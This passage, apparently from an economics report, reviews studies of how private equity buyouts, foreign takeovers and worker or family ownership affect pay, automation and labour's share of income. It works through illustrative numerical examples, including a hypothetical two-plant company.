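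The gains were concentrated in jobs where analysing data, solving problems or using computers is important. People who left within about 1.3 years of the buyout gained little, which suggests that those who stayed longer learned useful skills from the new systems. Only people in these jobs earned more afterwards, and mainly if they worked for companies that used a lot of information technology.

Some of the estimates look too large. At companies that greatly increased their hiring of technology staff, the estimated gain in time employed is 17 percentage points. If comparison workers there were employed 82 per cent of the time, which is the average, workers at the bought-out companies would have been employed 99 per cent of the time. Private equity firms also choose which companies to buy, and may prefer those with good prospects. Agrawal and Tambe found no similar advantage among people who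 had left the same companies before the buyout, which makes it less likely that the companies simply employed better workers.

The résumés also miss people who don't look for work online, some of whom may have lost the most. *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization* (2017) used records that link employees to their employers and found that buyouts generally did not make unemployment more likely. But the likelihood of unemployment doubled for people in routine or easily offshored jobs at less productive firms. The paper argues that new owners push managers to carry out automation and offshoring the managers had put off.

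These findings are compatible, because an analyst may learn a new system and move to a better job while a clerk loses work to it. Neither outcome shows how labour's share changed at the company. If the analyst gets a raise by moving to another employer, the raise appears in that employer's payroll.

### Buyouts and pay, with or without technology

Much of the research on private equity does not separate the effects of technology from those of other changes after a buyout. In *Private Equity and Workers*, Herkenhoff, Lerner and colleagues (2025) linked American buyouts to records of workers and their employers to test whether new owners use power over local wages, break unwritten promises to managers and high earners, or move workers to where they produce more.

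*Private Equity and Workers* finds that private equity owners shrank less productive plants relative to productive ones and moved high-wage workers to the productive plants. It finds no evidence that they cut pay or jobs more where employers have more power over local workers. Wages fell, but by similar amounts for managers and top earners as for other workers.

Moving work between plants can lower a company's labour share without any automation, just as reallocation between firms can lower a sector's. The table shows a hypothetical company.

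| | Productive plant | Less productive plant | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Value added before | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Payroll before | 300 | 280 | 580 |
| Labour share before | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| People after | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Value added after | 840 | 240 | 1,080 |
| Payroll after | 420 | 168 | 588 |
| Labour share after | 50% | 70% | 54.4% |

The company employs as many people as before and its average pay rises slightly, but its labour share falls by 3.6 percentage points. A study based only on the company's accounts could attribute the fall to any software the new owners had installed.

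Private equity owners also seem to pay employees less. Gartenberg and Pak (2023), in *How Does Corporate Ownership Affect Employee Compensation?*, compared more than 20 million pay records from 897 American companies between 2008 and 2018. Companies owned by private equity paid 4.9 per cent less than other privately held companies for comparable jobs. Low-skilled staff received lower base salaries, while highly skilled staff mostly received smaller bonuses and fewer shares.

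Gartenberg and Pak suggest that the growth of private equity ownership has contributed to the fall in labour's share, but lower pay at these companies can't explain much of the fall. By their figures, companies under private equity management employ nearly 10 per cent of American workers. If a tenth of the workforce earns 4.9 per cent less and output stays the same, a national labour share of 60 per cent falls by only 0.3 points, a small part of the American decline since 2000. The pay gap also doesn't show that the owners cut anyone's pay, because they may have bought companies that already paid less.

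It is not clear that the owners kept the money, since Gartenberg and Pak found no link between lower pay and higher profits. If a company with value added of 100 cuts its payroll from 60 to 57.1 and the owners keep the difference, its labour share falls from 60 to 57.1 per cent. If profit instead stays at 40, value added falls to 97.1 and the labour share falls only to 58.8 per cent.

Private equity buyouts in France narrowed pay gaps within companies. Fang, Goldman and Roulet (*Private Equity and Pay Gaps Inside the Firm*, *Journal of Finance*, August 2026) followed 813 companies bought between 1994 and 2017 and compared them with similar companies. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th fell by 3 per cent, the gap between managers and other staff by 4 per cent, and the gap between men and women by 9 per cent.

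Managers left and joined more often after a buyout. Those who left had earned 2.6 per cent more than comparable managers, and their replacements earned 7.1 per cent less. Managers' average pay therefore fell by 5.2 per cent relative to other companies, without any need to cut the pay of those who stayed. Pay for everyone else kept pace. Fang and colleagues had considered whether new technology might widen pay gaps by favouring skilled workers, but turnover among highly paid staff outweighed any such effect.

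Employment and profitability also rose at the French companies. If managers receive 30 per cent of payroll, the fall in their pay would lower average pay by about 1.6 per cent. With value added per worker unchanged, a labour share of 60 per cent would then fall to 59.1 per cent. This is only an illustration, because Fang and colleagues report pay, jobs and profitability but not labour's share.

Isen, Richmond and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Buyouts with Payouts* that recent US buyouts had at most small effects on the vast majority of employees. Job losses were larger for some groups, including managers, when a private equity owner bought a company to add to one it already owned.

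### Foreign owners

Foreign takeovers provide the most direct evidence linking ownership, robots and labour's share. In the Spanish data, Leone followed 3,128 firms up to 2014, including 102 manufacturers that foreign multinationals bought. After a takeover, labour's share fell by about 6 percentage points and the probability of using robots rose by 17 points. Labour's share fell by about 2 points in firms that adopted robots, regardless of who owned the firm.

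Leone attributes a third of the fall in labour's share after a takeover to robots, because the share falls by 2 percentage points when a firm adopts robots and by 6 after a takeover. But takeovers led only about 17 per cent of acquired firms to adopt robots that they would not otherwise have had. Averaged across all acquired firms, that gives a fall of about 0.34 points, or 6 per cent of the total. Robots could explain a third only if they lowered labour's share about six times as much at acquired firms as at others. Most of the fall must therefore have come from something else that the new owners did.

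One possible explanation is that they bought more from other firms. Leone divides the wage bill by the sum of wages and purchased inputs, so this measure falls when a firm buys more materials or components. Spending on inputs rose by 39 per cent after a takeover, while employment rose by 12 per cent and labour costs per worker by 3 per cent.

Still, labour's share of value added probably fell too. Leone reports that value added rose by about 25 per cent. If that figure refers to the whole firm, a payroll of 60 out of 100 became 69 out of 125, and labour's share fell from 60 to 55 per cent. If it refers to value added per worker, the fall was larger.

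Leone also asked why foreign-owned firms bought robots. Access to export markets through the parent company predicted adoption best, and Leone found no sign that the parent made robots cheaper to adopt. A factory that starts supplying a multinational's customers across Europe has to produce more, and robots are one way to do that. A domestic owner who found the same customers might well buy robots too.

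*Importing Automation and Wage Inequality through Foreign Acquisitions*, by Gardberg, Heyman and Tåg, uses two decades of Swedish data to study how foreign acquisitions affect workers, and distinguishes buyers that specialise in software from those that specialise in robotics. Wages fell by up to 5.2 per cent after acquisitions, and workers whose tasks suited the buyer's technology were most affected. A later version, *Merger Synergies, Task Exposure, and Worker Careers*, reports that the average effect on wages was close to zero because some groups gained while others lost.

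In the Netherlands, *Automation Worker Dynamics in MNEs and domestic firms* tracked workers at automating firms from 2010 to 2021. Multinationals that automated lost more workers than domestic firms did, but paid higher wages. Together, these differences could raise or lower labour's share of income, which neither the Swedish nor the Dutch results include.

### Workers and families as owners

If workers own part of their firm, a fall in labour's share does not necessarily leave them worse off. Suppose a firm with value added of 100 pays its staff 60 in wages and 25 in dividends because they own most of its shares. It then automates, cuts its wage bill to 50 and raises their dividends to 35. Labour's share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, but the same people still receive 85. If the firm instead cuts its wage bill by dismissing workers who own no shares, those workers lose their wages and receive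 no dividends.

Giving employees some shares may not be enough to change how a firm divides its gains. *何以缩小企业薪酬差距* finds that automation narrowed pay gaps, and that employee share plans strengthened this effect only when they were part of reforms that brought other investors into state-owned firms.

Families that run their own firms may take their pay as profit, like the owners of American pass-through businesses. Suppose a family workshop has value added of 100, pays its employees 40, and the family takes 30 for its own work as profit. The recorded labour share is 40 per cent. If a multinational buys the workshop and pays managers 30 to do the family's work, the recorded share immediately rises to 70 per cent, even if the new owner plans to automate half of the work.
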